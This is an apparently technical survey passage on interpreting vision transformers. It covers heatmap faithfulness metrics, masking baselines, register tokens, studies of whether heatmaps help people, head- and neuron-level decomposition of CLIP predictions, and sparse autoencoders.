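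Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo. Applied to patches, SaCo sorts them by score, splits the ranking into K groups of equal size and adds up the scores in each group to get its salience. It then covers one group at a time, leaving the others visible, and records how far the probability falls. For every pair of groups, the difference in salience counts as positive if the group with more salience had at least as large an effect, and as negative otherwise. The coefficient is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it lies between −1 and 1. With 14 groups of 14 patches, the test takes 15 runs of the model, including one on the original image.

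Suppose three groups have salience 5, 3 and 1, and covering them lowers the probability by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.05.

| Groups compared | Difference in salience | Effects | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 2 | 0.3 is less than 0.4 | −2 |
| 5 and 1 | 4 | 0.3 is more than 0.05 | +4 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 0.4 is more than 0.05 | +2 |

The contributions add up to 4 and the absolute differences to 8, so SaCo is 4/8 = 0.5. The faithfulness correlation for the same groups, covered one at a time, is 0.69. For pixel flipping, suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and the groups' effects add up. Covering the groups in the heatmap's order lowers it to 0.6, 0.2 and then 0.15, an average of 0.32. The best possible order would average 0.28. So ranking the top two groups in the wrong order hardly changes the pixel-flipping result but cuts SaCo from 1 to 0.5.

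SaCo also depends on how the salience values are spread. Squaring the three values gives 25, 9 and 1, which keeps the ranking the same but lowers SaCo to 16/48 = 0.33. It is best to test the raw map, not a version with the contrast increased for display.

### How the methods score

Wu and colleagues compared ten heatmap methods on three models (ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B) and three image datasets. They added a random map, which gives every pixel a score drawn by chance, and filled covered pixels with the image's average value. These are some of their SaCo scores on ImageNet, averaged over the models:

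| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMM | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Random maps scored close to zero. Among the attention methods, gradients made the largest difference. With 10 groups, multiplying the last layer's attention by its gradient raised the score from 0.18 to 0.38, while combining all layers without gradients raised it only to 0.25. The gap between TransMM and ATTCAT, two methods that combine attention with gradients, depends on the number of groups, and with 20 groups they are practically tied. Grad-CAM's low score applies to the version that Chefer and colleagues used.

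On the older metrics, which all cover pixels cumulatively, the random map did about as well as serious methods and sometimes beat relevance propagation and ATTCAT. In one photograph of a linnet, a small finch, covering the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by relevance propagation, by raw attention or at random. How the methods placed also depended on the order of removal. Integrated Gradients came first on the three metrics that start with the most important pixels but last on the one that starts with the least important.

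On single images, SaCo's rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of the four older metrics, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the older metrics fail to capture faithfulness. The correlations show that SaCo measures something else, but not that it ranks the serious methods correctly. Its score of zero for random maps is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it follows from the formula. When scores are random, each pair is as likely to count against the map as for it.

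Methods that use gradients also beat plain rollout in newer comparisons. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) covered all 196 patches of ImageNet images one by one, in one run starting with the patches the heatmap ranked highest and in another with those it ranked lowest. Each method's score was the area under the lowest-first curve minus the area under the highest-first curve, so higher is better. Rollout scored 0.269, relevance propagation 0.340, AGCAM (which combines attention with gradients) 0.369, and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.382. BiCAM keeps evidence against a class as well as for it. It did better than AGCAM when the lowest-ranked patches were covered first, but slightly worse when the highest-ranked were.

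*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) reports that Grad-CAM consistently outperformed a class-specific form of rollout on four models. But in its results for blood-cell images, Grad-CAM had a worse deletion score than rollout on the standard ViT (0.60 against 0.42, where lower is better) and the same insertion score. DINO, a ViT trained without labels, had the best scores, and the paper concludes that it is the easiest model to explain. But a model that loses confidence quickly under any masking will get a low deletion score with any map, which could also explain DINO's result. Scoring a random map on each model would have distinguished between the two explanations.

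### What distorts the tests

The measured effect of covering a patch depends on what replaces it, which is called the baseline. Covering a black nose with black leaves it almost unchanged, so the measured effect is close to zero however much the model relied on the nose. Filling each patch with its own average colour leaves a lawn green. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that this kind of filling hid less from a classifier than using one colour for all segments, and that the problem grew as the segments got smaller. With a ViT, researchers can instead delete the patch's token, which avoids choosing a colour but gives the model an unusually short input sequence.

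Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) note in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a test also favours heatmap methods that share its baseline. For instance, Integrated Gradients computed from a black image has an advantage when the test paints patches black. Cui and Fan (2026) add in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* that a model still outputs class scores for a completely black image, so the lowest point of a removal curve does not represent an absence of evidence. They prefer to measure the gap between the total of the attributions and the change in output it should account for. However, a map can get this total right and still divide it wrongly among the patches.

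A more modest precaution is to repeat the test with a different patch replacement. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which studies a different kind of vision model, chose mean-colour replacement as its main test in advance, then repeated the comparison with blurred patches. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its ViT-B/16 results over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. Separate results would be more useful, because an average can hide the fact that a method leads under only one replacement.

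A photograph full of holes is unlike anything in the training data, however the holes are filled, and some of the fall in the logit comes from that damage. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) showed this by using random noise in place of a heatmap, and traced part of the decline to isolated pixels. Random maps probably do so well in cumulative tests because they scatter holes over the whole picture, while a good heatmap's top pixels lie close together. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled the gaps by inpainting, which continues the surrounding image, to avoid visible artefacts. Even so, with Integrated Gradients the output fell fastest at first and then stopped falling. The review relates this to adversarial examples, in which small changes fool a model without removing what a person would recognize.

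Another remedy is to retrain the model on the masked images, so that holes are no longer unusual. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) uses two versions of this: ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked pixels before retraining, and KAR, which keeps them. Retraining is suitable for comparing methods but not for explaining one prediction, because it produces a different model. If the fur is missing from the training photographs, for example, the new model may learn to rely on the grass.

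Cumulative removal has another drawback, which was Wu and colleagues' main reason for designing SaCo. The lowest-ranked 10% of pixels are removed only after the other 90%, so the test never measures their effect in an otherwise intact picture. SaCo solves this by covering one group at a time, but it misses redundancy. If either of two regions is enough for a high logit, SaCo penalizes a map that correctly highlights both, while pixel flipping detects the drop once both are covered. For the dog photograph, it therefore makes sense to run both tests with at least two replacement values, and to test a random map the same way.

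### Randomized weights and planted shortcuts

A heatmap can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model, such as following the edges in the photograph. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a method may do well on localization and removal tests while being largely independent of the model it is meant to explain, so it adds a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The researcher replaces the final layer's weights with random numbers, computes the heatmap again, and measures how similar it is to the original. Then they randomize the next layer down as well, and so on towards the input. If the map stays the same, it can't explain what the model learned. *Saliency Cards* (2022) lists this among tests of model sensitivity, along with the opposite check that similar models produce similar maps.

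Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, ran the check on a ViT-B/16 trained on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM passed, since the rank correlation between its maps before and after was −0.125 with a random classification layer and 0.154 with a random last block as well. Yet the brightest point of the trained model's maps fell inside the area outlined by radiologists for only 38.1% of findings, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists marked themselves. The model may have used something outside the outlined area. But the maps also agreed poorly with two other attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, about how strongly the evidence was concentrated in the chest (correlations of 0.08 to 0.22), while LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well with each other (0.51 to 0.62).

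Passing is weak evidence that a heatmap is good, since a map of fresh random noise would pass too. Plain rollout automatically fails the first step because it never uses the classification layer.

A more demanding check is to add a cause to the images and see whether the heatmap highlights it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a marker to one corner of the training images of one class, much like the watermark on the dog photographs. The model was right on 98.0% of test images with the marker and 63.0% of those without it. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell in that corner on every marked image. It also fell there on 92% of clean images, compared with 56% for a simple gradient map. The textbook attributes this to the model's continuing reliance on that corner. The maps do show where the model is sensitive, but a bright corner in a single heatmap doesn't establish that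 the corner contained a marker. To test the watermark in the dog photograph, one would paint it out and compare the logit and the map before and after.

### One score, several possible reasons

A heatmap can pass all these tests and still not show why the model made its prediction. Suppose two patches contribute to the "dog" logit as follows, and covering a patch removes its whole contribution.

| | Fur | Grass | Watermark | Heatmap score | Fall in logit when covered |
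|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | +5 | −2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch B | 0 | 0 | +3 | 3 | 3 |

A perfect heatmap gives both patches a score of 3. Pixel flipping, faithfulness correlation and SaCo can't distinguish them either, because these tests only use the effect of covering whole patches, which is the same for both. But if the lawn were sand, patch A's contribution would rise from 3 to 5, while patch B's would stay at 3. If the agency stopped using its watermark, patch B's contribution would disappear. A third patch, in which fur added 2 and grass subtracted 2, would score 0, the same as a patch of empty sky.

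Finer maps help only if the properties occupy different pixels, and the colour, texture and outline of the fur often occupy the same pixels. Other properties, such as the overall brightness of the picture, have no location at all. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) notes that heatmaps in general can highlight only features that belong to some region of pixels. To separate fur from grass in patch A, a researcher has to measure and change the features for each inside the network.

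### When a token stops describing its patch

Another difficulty is that, after several layers, a patch token may contain little about its own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that most output patch tokens of DINOv2-g, a large 40-layer ViT, had a norm (vector length) between 0 and 100, while 2.37% had a norm above 150. These outliers emerged around layer 15, mostly in uniform background areas where a patch resembles its neighbours.

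Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what information they contained. A classifier could identify the patch's position in the grid 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. Reconstructing the patch's pixels also worked less well from high-norm tokens. But high-norm tokens were better for recognizing what the whole image showed. In one dataset, a classifier could identify the aircraft model from a single high-norm token in 79.1% of images, compared with 17.1% from an ordinary token. They interpret this to mean that the network finds patches with little useful information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

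In the dog photograph, such a token could be at a patch of empty lawn and hold information about the dog. If the class token attended to it, the lawn would look bright in a raw attention map. TransMM traces part of the token's content back to the patches it came from, but it also assigns relevance to the lawn patch, because each token's row in R starts with a 1 in that token's own position. Someone reading the map would wrongly conclude that the model had used the grass.

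To remove the outliers, Darcet and colleagues propose adding extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model discards at the end. In models trained with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, though they used four. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed (for DINOv2, 84.3% without registers and 84.8% with them). On one dataset, object discovery, which relies on clean patch tokens, improved from 35.3 to 55.4 for DINOv2 but fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

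Darcet and colleagues saw outliers only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, also found them in small models, including the Base size of OpenCLIP. The original DINO doesn't have them. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that high-norm tokens carry global information in several standard ViTs, but the loss of position information was less consistent. In DINOv2-g, accuracy at identifying a token's position was 45.5% for ordinary tokens and 7.6% for outliers, while in OpenCLIP-B it was low for both (6.8% and 8.2%). They also found bright spots in attention maps where the token's norm was normal, so checking the norms of the patch tokens, though quick, won't catch every case.

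Retraining a model with registers takes a lot of compute and produces a different model from the one whose prediction needed explaining. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) describe a method that avoids retraining in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, they found that fewer than ten neurons in the MLP of layer 6 were consistently very active at the outlier positions. Their method finds such neurons by averaging activations over those positions. It then appends a token of zeros to the input and runs the image through the network. For each of these neurons, it copies the highest activation found at any token to the new token and sets the activation everywhere else to zero. The high norm then appears on the added token instead of on a patch.

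OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 71.3% both before and after this change. Setting the neurons to zero without adding an extra token lowered it by about 20%. The network therefore relies heavily on the stored information, but doesn't need to store it in that particular patch. For the same reason, covering a patch in the photograph is a different test from removing its token deep in the network. Covering the empty piece of lawn may have no effect, since the network could use another patch for storage, but deleting the token at layer 10 could remove much of what the model has gathered about the dog.

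### Whether heatmaps help people

Most experiments with people used convolutional networks, but the task of reading a heatmap is the same. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an early one, in which 50 participants used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. In the 2020 study of convolutional networks, participants who had seen heatmaps made by relevance propagation predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time. When the network was wrong, their accuracy fell to 43.8% for objects it had missed and 49.2% for false alarms.

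Colin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 participants. People studied a few images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then predicted the model's output on new images without heatmaps, so they could succeed only if they had learned a rule. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. After three rounds of training, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted its output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those without heatmaps. Heatmaps also helped with a model that classified leaves. But when people had to understand why a model confused kit foxes with red foxes, none of the six heatmap methods helped significantly, and the Grad-CAM group scored 54.1%, compared with 58.8% for those without heatmaps.

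Methods that scored higher on the deletion test weren't more helpful to people and, if anything, were slightly less so. Heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The snow behind a wolf is easy to tell from grass, so knowing where to look is enough. The ears of two kinds of fox look much alike, and a highlighted ear doesn't show whether its shape, size or colour made the difference. Colin and colleagues conclude that heatmaps convey "where" but not "what", and that making them more faithful would not fix this.

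Later work has been no more encouraging. A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that other forms of explanation usually outperformed heatmaps, and that heatmaps did worse than a plain confidence score in most comparisons of the two. Kares, Speith and Zhang (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found that different methods did best on participants' ratings, task performance and mathematical metrics.

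Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could flag a classifier's errors without a human reader. For each X-ray, they measured how strongly the heatmap was concentrated on the chest, assuming that a heatmap highlighting areas outside it would signal a mistake. For the ViT at the hospital that supplied the training data, this measure separated correct alarms from false ones with a score of 0.524, where 0.5 is chance, apparently because the heatmaps for wrong diagnoses usually highlight reasonable places too. The model's own confidence scored 0.660. Adding the heatmap measure to a confidence-based detector never improved its score by more than 0.011, either at that hospital or at two other test sites.

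In all the experiments with real models, people may have failed because the heatmaps were wrong. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, ruled this out by simulating the classifier. Their 200 participants saw curves whose class depended on a peak or valley at a random place, with a heatmap that marked all or only part of the right stretch. Participants predicted the class 69.0% of the time with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% when the heatmap covered 85% of the stretch, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Marking the correct location clearly helped, although the study could not establish whether 100% coverage was better than 85%. Yet of the 51 people who got fully correct heatmaps, only 14 could say afterwards that the classifier had used peaks and valleys. Another 31 named something else, such as the curve's overall trend, and 6 named no pattern.

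## Dividing the prediction among layers, attention heads and tokens

A heatmap gives each patch a single score, even when fur in that patch raises the "dog" logit and grass lowers it. A researcher can also split the logit into contributions from different parts of the network. If one attention head mostly carries information about animals and another about places, splitting a patch's score between the two heads partly separates the effect of the fur from that of the grass.

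### Why the logit splits into a sum

In ViT-B/16, the class token's final vector z is its starting value plus the outputs of 12 attention steps and 12 MLPs. Let w be the weights for "dog" in the classification layer, and b the bias. Without the last LayerNorm, the "dog" logit would be w · z + b, and each of the 25 terms in z would add its dot product with w.

LayerNorm complicates this. It computes

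LayerNorm(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the mean of z's entries, σ is their spread, and γ and β are learned vectors. The mean is easy to divide, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. But σ depends on all 25 terms together. The usual solution is to run the image through the model, record σ and treat it as a constant. For a component that adds the vector c to the class token, this gives

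direct contribution = w · (γ ⊙ (c − mean of c)) / σ

The direct contributions and the constant w · β + b add up to the logit. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) instead divides the terms for μ and β equally among the components, which changes the individual contributions but not the total.

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) calls holding σ constant a "fixed-scale approximation". The approximation matters when someone reads a component's contribution as the effect of removing that component. Suppose two heads supply 6 and 2 before division by σ, and σ is 4. Their direct contributions are 1.5 and 0.5. If removing the first head lowers σ to 2, the second head contributes 1, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 1.5.

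Attention outputs can be split further by head and token. Each head adds a weighted sum over tokens to the class token, so each token's part is its attention weight times its value vector, passed through the head's share of the output layer. With 12 layers, 12 heads and 197 tokens, ViT-B/16 has 28,368 such parts per image, all computed from one forward pass. Summing them over tokens gives each head's contribution, and summing over heads and layers gives a heatmap. But these are the tokens as they enter each layer, and by then they may hold information from other patches.

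The same arithmetic works for a difference between two logits. For the dog photograph, replacing w with the "dog" weights minus the "sheep" weights gives each head's contribution to the difference between the "dog" and "sheep" logits. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies this method to BEiT, a ViT whose outputs are entries in a visual codebook, to find heads that favour completing a shape as a convex figure rather than as concave ground.

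### Which layers of CLIP contribute directly

In CLIP, the vector for a phrase such as "a dog" takes the place of the class weights. One can therefore project every contribution into the space shared with text and compare it with any phrase. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to study three OpenCLIP models.

They first used mean ablation to find which layers matter, replacing each component's direct contribution with its average over the ImageNet validation images and measuring the resulting classifier's accuracy. Replacing the direct contributions of all MLPs at once lowered accuracy only from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. Replacing those of all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but replacing those of the last four as well reduced accuracy drastically.

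The MLPs and early layers may still be important, because the test changes only the terms in the final sum, and the late attention layers still receive everything the earlier layers computed. For example, an MLP in the middle of the network might detect fur and write the result to a patch token, and a late head might then copy it to the class token. The direct contribution would be attributed entirely to the head.

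### Describing a head with text

To find out what the late heads respond to, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with one head's contributions to many images, and with 3,498 short image descriptions that they generated with ChatGPT and turned into vectors with CLIP's text encoder. It then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the dot product of every description with the head's contribution to every image.
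2. Select the description whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Subtract the selected direction from the head's contributions and from the other descriptions.

TextSpan uses variance because a head that pushed every image equally towards "red" would not help to tell images apart. The subtraction prevents the algorithm from selecting near-synonyms. For example, suppose a head's contributions to four images are (3, 1), (−3, 1), (3, −1) and (−3, −1), with "red" at (1, 0), "orange" at (0.8, 0.6) and "striped" at (0, 1). The variances are 9 for "red", 6.12 for "orange" and 1 for "striped", so TextSpan selects "red" first. The subtraction then reduces "orange" to (0, 0.6), with a variance of 0.36, so TextSpan selects "striped" second.

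In ViT-L, the last four layers have 64 heads. For some of them, the first few descriptions clearly share a theme. These are examples, with layers and heads numbered from 0:

| Layer, head | Apparent role | First three descriptions, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 22, 11 | Colour | Charcoal gray; sepia-toned; white backdrop |
| 22, 1 | Shape | Semicircular arch; isosceles triangle; oval |
| 22, 2 | Kind of place | Urban park; home interior; subway station |
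| 21, 11 | Geographic location | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro |
| 22, 8 | Letters | The letters V, F and D |
| 22, 6 | Animals | Wildlife; soaring birds; dogs |
| 21, 4 | None obvious | Dogs; a bridge; the letter R |

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the descriptions by keeping only the part of each late head's contribution that lay along its 60 selected descriptions and replacing all other components with their averages. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. This result is limited support for the descriptions, because a ViT-L head's value vectors have only 64 numbers. The head's output can therefore vary in only about 64 directions, and almost any 60 distinct directions would preserve most of it. Stronger evidence is that the generated descriptions preserved more accuracy than common English words or random directions at every set size tested, from 10 to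 60.

Splitting the prediction by token is another check. For a picture containing the Eiffel Tower, the strongest description for one geographic head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the contributing tokens were those on the tower. Adding up all heads gave heatmaps for class names that matched object outlines better than Chefer and colleagues' relevance propagation did (54.5% overlap against 47.5%). As with other heatmaps, this overlap doesn't measure faithfulness.

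### Removing the heads tied to the background

If the heads have the roles assigned to them, removing the location heads should make CLIP rely less on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. CLIP often mistakes a land bird on water for a water bird, and a water bird on land for a land bird. They labelled the heads by hand from the TextSpan descriptions, then replaced the direct contributions of all heads for geographic location or kind of place with their averages. For comparison, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. The table gives accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest accuracy.

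| Heads removed | ViT-H/14 (%) | ViT-L/14 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 47.7 | 45.6 |
| Location heads | 43.3 | 72.9 | 57.5 |
| Ten random heads, best trial | 37.0 | 57.7 | 52.3 |

For ViT-L, the gain of 25.2 points came from land birds on water, while accuracy on the two combinations with a matching background barely changed. The best random removal gained 10 points, so not all of the improvement is evidence for the head roles. For ViT-H, accuracy on the worst group stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on water birds on water also fell, from 69.8% to 62.3%, as expected if the background had been helping the model classify them.

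Other work confirms that a random baseline is necessary. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads of a ViT-B CLIP in turn and found that removing one could raise image-retrieval recall by up to 1.2%. An improvement after removing a head therefore doesn't prove that the head carried background information. A wrong answer on an unusual background also doesn't prove that the background caused the error. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2026) found that many such errors in CLIP models come from viewpoint, object size or confusion between similar classes.

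*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) replaces hand labelling with a contrastive method that finds the attention heads behind a spurious cue and those useful for the task. It removes the heads behind the cue and strengthens the contribution of the useful ones. On benchmarks with background and gender biases, it reports a gain of over 50% in worst-group accuracy compared with other training-free methods.

### Neurons that act through later heads

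The MLPs' small direct contribution does not explain what their neurons do. Ablation, the obvious way to measure a neuron's whole effect (called its indirect effect), can make an important neuron appear to do little. This is because networks often store the same information in several neurons, and later layers can compensate for a missing one (self-repair).

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, instead followed one route: from the neuron to a token, from there through a later attention head to the class token, and then directly to the output. They call the result the second-order effect:

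second-order effect = sum over later heads and tokens of (neuron's activation at the token × class token's attention weight on it) × (neuron's output direction, as transformed by the head and the final projection)

If a neuron has an activation of 2 on a fur patch, a later head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.1, and the transformed direction has a dot product of 3 with "a dog", this path adds 2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 to the score before normalization. The attention weights keep their values from the original run.

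In a 12-layer CLIP model, ViT-B/32, replacing the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the neurons' activations and letting the later layers respond left it at 52.3%. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair. The first test measures how much information the neurons normally supply through their second-order effects, and the second measures what happens to the prediction without the neurons. A researcher would need the second kind of test to claim that the model needed a fur neuron to predict "dog".

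The second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct contributions. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in CLIP's shared space captured most of its contribution. Gandelsman and colleagues wrote that direction as a weighted sum of text descriptions. They needed 128 descriptions per neuron to bring accuracy close to the original, and a neuron's descriptions were often unrelated to each other. One neuron, for example, pushed the output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

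They then used these accidental links to fool the model. To make it mistake a dog for a deer, they looked for words that shared neurons with "deer" and generated pictures of dogs with the things those words named. On average, 22.7 of 100 such pictures fooled the classifier, compared with 6.3 when they used indirect effects and 0.3 when they chose the neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, the success rate was only 5.3% to 8.0%, but this was still higher than the alternatives, so the descriptions do predict some of the model's mistakes.

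Like LibraGrad, the second-order effect leaves out changes in where tokens attend, which a neuron can cause through the queries and keys of later heads. It also leaves out a neuron's effects on other neurons.

### ViTs without a text encoder

For an ordinary classifier, computing the direct contributions to the "dog" logit requires only the model's own class weights. Naming what the attention heads respond to is harder, because their outputs don't lie in a space shared with text. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) addressed this problem for DeiT, DINO, DINOv2, Swin and MaxViT.

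The first program, RepDecompose, works backward through the recorded computation from the final representation. It splits every sum and stops at non-linear operations, so nobody has to derive the formula again for each architecture. The second, CompAlign, learns a linear map from each component's output to CLIP's space. Training makes the mapped outputs add up to a vector close to CLIP's vector for the image. It also keeps each map close to a rotation, so a feature that dominates a head's output still dominates it after mapping.

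The translation into CLIP's space is approximate. For DeiT, Balasubramanian and colleagues ran TextSpan on each component twice, once with the classifier's own class vectors and once with the mapped outputs and CLIP's vectors for the same class names. On average, the two runs agreed on only 18.5% of the top ten names, and on 8% when all components shared a single map. If a classifier has suitable classes of its own, it seems safer to use those to describe its heads.

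They also found that only some ViTs have their direct contributions concentrated in the last few layers. In CLIP and DINOv2, replacing the last few layers' contributions with their averages quickly brought ImageNet accuracy to zero. In the models trained on ImageNet, they had to replace the contributions of more than half the layers before accuracy reached zero. An ImageNet classifier therefore requires searching more layers than CLIP does.

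Roles were also spread over many heads, so the researchers scored every combination of component and property instead of giving each head one label. For "location", they took the directions corresponding to phrases such as "beach", "forest" and "city", and measured how closely the component's output along those directions tracked that of the whole representation across images. Replacing the ten components most specific to location with their averages raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.3% to 81.5% for DeiT, from 80.0% to 91.1% for DINO and from 50.7% to 74.4% for CLIP. In CLIP, it also lowered accuracy for birds on matching backgrounds, for example from 94.8% to 85.7% for land birds on land.

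### Scoring heads by intervention

*CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) scores heads without using text, by running the model with each head removed. The scores include effects that pass through later layers. The method uses images that the model classifies correctly.

1. For each image, learn a mask that preserves the model's prediction while filling the rest of the picture with its mean colour. The 35% of pixels with the highest mask values count as foreground.
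2. Remove the background and measure how much the predicted probabilities change, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most log 2, about 0.69. This is the background information gain.
3. Set one head to zero, measure the background gain again, and take the average fall over all images as the head's score.
4. Remove the 16 heads with the highest scores.

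If removing the background changes the prediction by 0.10 with a head in place and by 0.06 without it, the head scores 0.04. Maliha and Hougen also compute a foreground gain, but the head score doesn't use it. A head that carries information about both fur and grass could therefore rank high, and removing it would also remove the useful information about fur. For a model with 144 heads, the procedure takes 541 forward passes per image, plus the backward passes for learning the mask.

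*CIGMA* reports that, across three vision-language models and three image datasets, accuracy rose by 7.6 to 24.8 percentage points and reliance on the background fell by 79.5% to 88.1%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy for one of the models, InternVL2-26B, rose from 68.9% to 86.2%, compared with 71.1% for MDP, an existing pruning method. The rankings were also stable across different sets of images, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

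When Maliha and Hougen removed only the early, middle or late heads among the 16, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.8 points each time. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains from removing all 16, unless the groups interact strongly.

The mask treats whatever region preserves the prediction as foreground, whether or not it contains the object. If the watermark in the dog photograph were enough on its own for the model to predict "dog", the mask might keep the watermark and treat the dog as background. *CIGMA* would then remove the heads that detect the dog, so it is worth checking the masks before trusting the scores.

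### Heads with several jobs and missing descriptions

Gandelsman and colleagues found many heads without a clear role, such as head 4 in layer 21 of ViT-L, which mixes dogs, bridges and letters. "An image with dogs" is among the top five descriptions of at least four heads. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) attributes this to CLIP having few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to encode several. A large contribution to "dog" from such a head doesn't show which of its concepts was responsible, and removing the head removes them all. Features from a sparse autoencoder provide a finer unit of analysis.

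A head may also seem to have no role because the list of descriptions lacks the right one. TextSpan always returns the best match from its list, even if none fits. Gandelsman and colleagues added descriptions of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours and letters, which made those roles easier to find than ones they hadn't thought of. The channels that Achtibat and colleagues linked to a watermark responded to thin white strokes. If a head did the same and the list had no phrase for this, TextSpan might label it "letters". CLIP does have heads that read text, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) notes that other researchers have also found them in late layers. A contribution from one of these heads is a reason to test whether the watermark affects the prediction, but it doesn't prove that it does.

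Because of the effects on later layers, a direct contribution is best used to rank candidates. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which studies models that predict text, ranks heads this way, then removes the selected heads together in one run and measures the effect instead of assuming that it equals the sum of their scores. For the dog photograph, a researcher would rank the heads by their contribution to "dog" minus "sheep", split the contributions of the top few by token to see whether they draw on the face, the lawn or the watermark, and then rerun the model with those heads' outputs set to their averages. If the logit difference changes much less than the contributions predicted, other parts of the network are probably compensating. If it changes much more, the heads also act through later layers.

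## Training a sparse autoencoder to find features

An attention head that responds to dogs, bridges and letters is too coarse to separate fur from grass. Researchers can instead look at single neurons, or train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to separate the features that neurons mix. Most recent work uses SAEs, but in late 2026 several researchers argued that they may be unnecessary, at least in some models.

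### The case against neurons

The standard argument, given by Anthropic (2023), is that many neurons are polysemantic, which makes them hard for humans to interpret. One of its examples, from Olah and colleagues, was a neuron in the early convolutional network InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later trained SAEs on the same network and found that some neurons that were uninterpretable by themselves helped represent interpretable features.

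For ViTs, the best evidence comes from Kim and colleagues. In each layer, they rated 640 visualizations of features and raw neurons as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which were which. Both they and 16 non-experts found the features more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Kim and colleagues also tried to account for predictions on 1,500 ImageNet images using only the most important units. Averaged over different numbers of units, features accounted for 94.1% of the logit in an ordinary ViT, compared with 61.4% for neurons. In CLIP, the figures were 82.3% and 32.4%.

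### The challenge of late 2026

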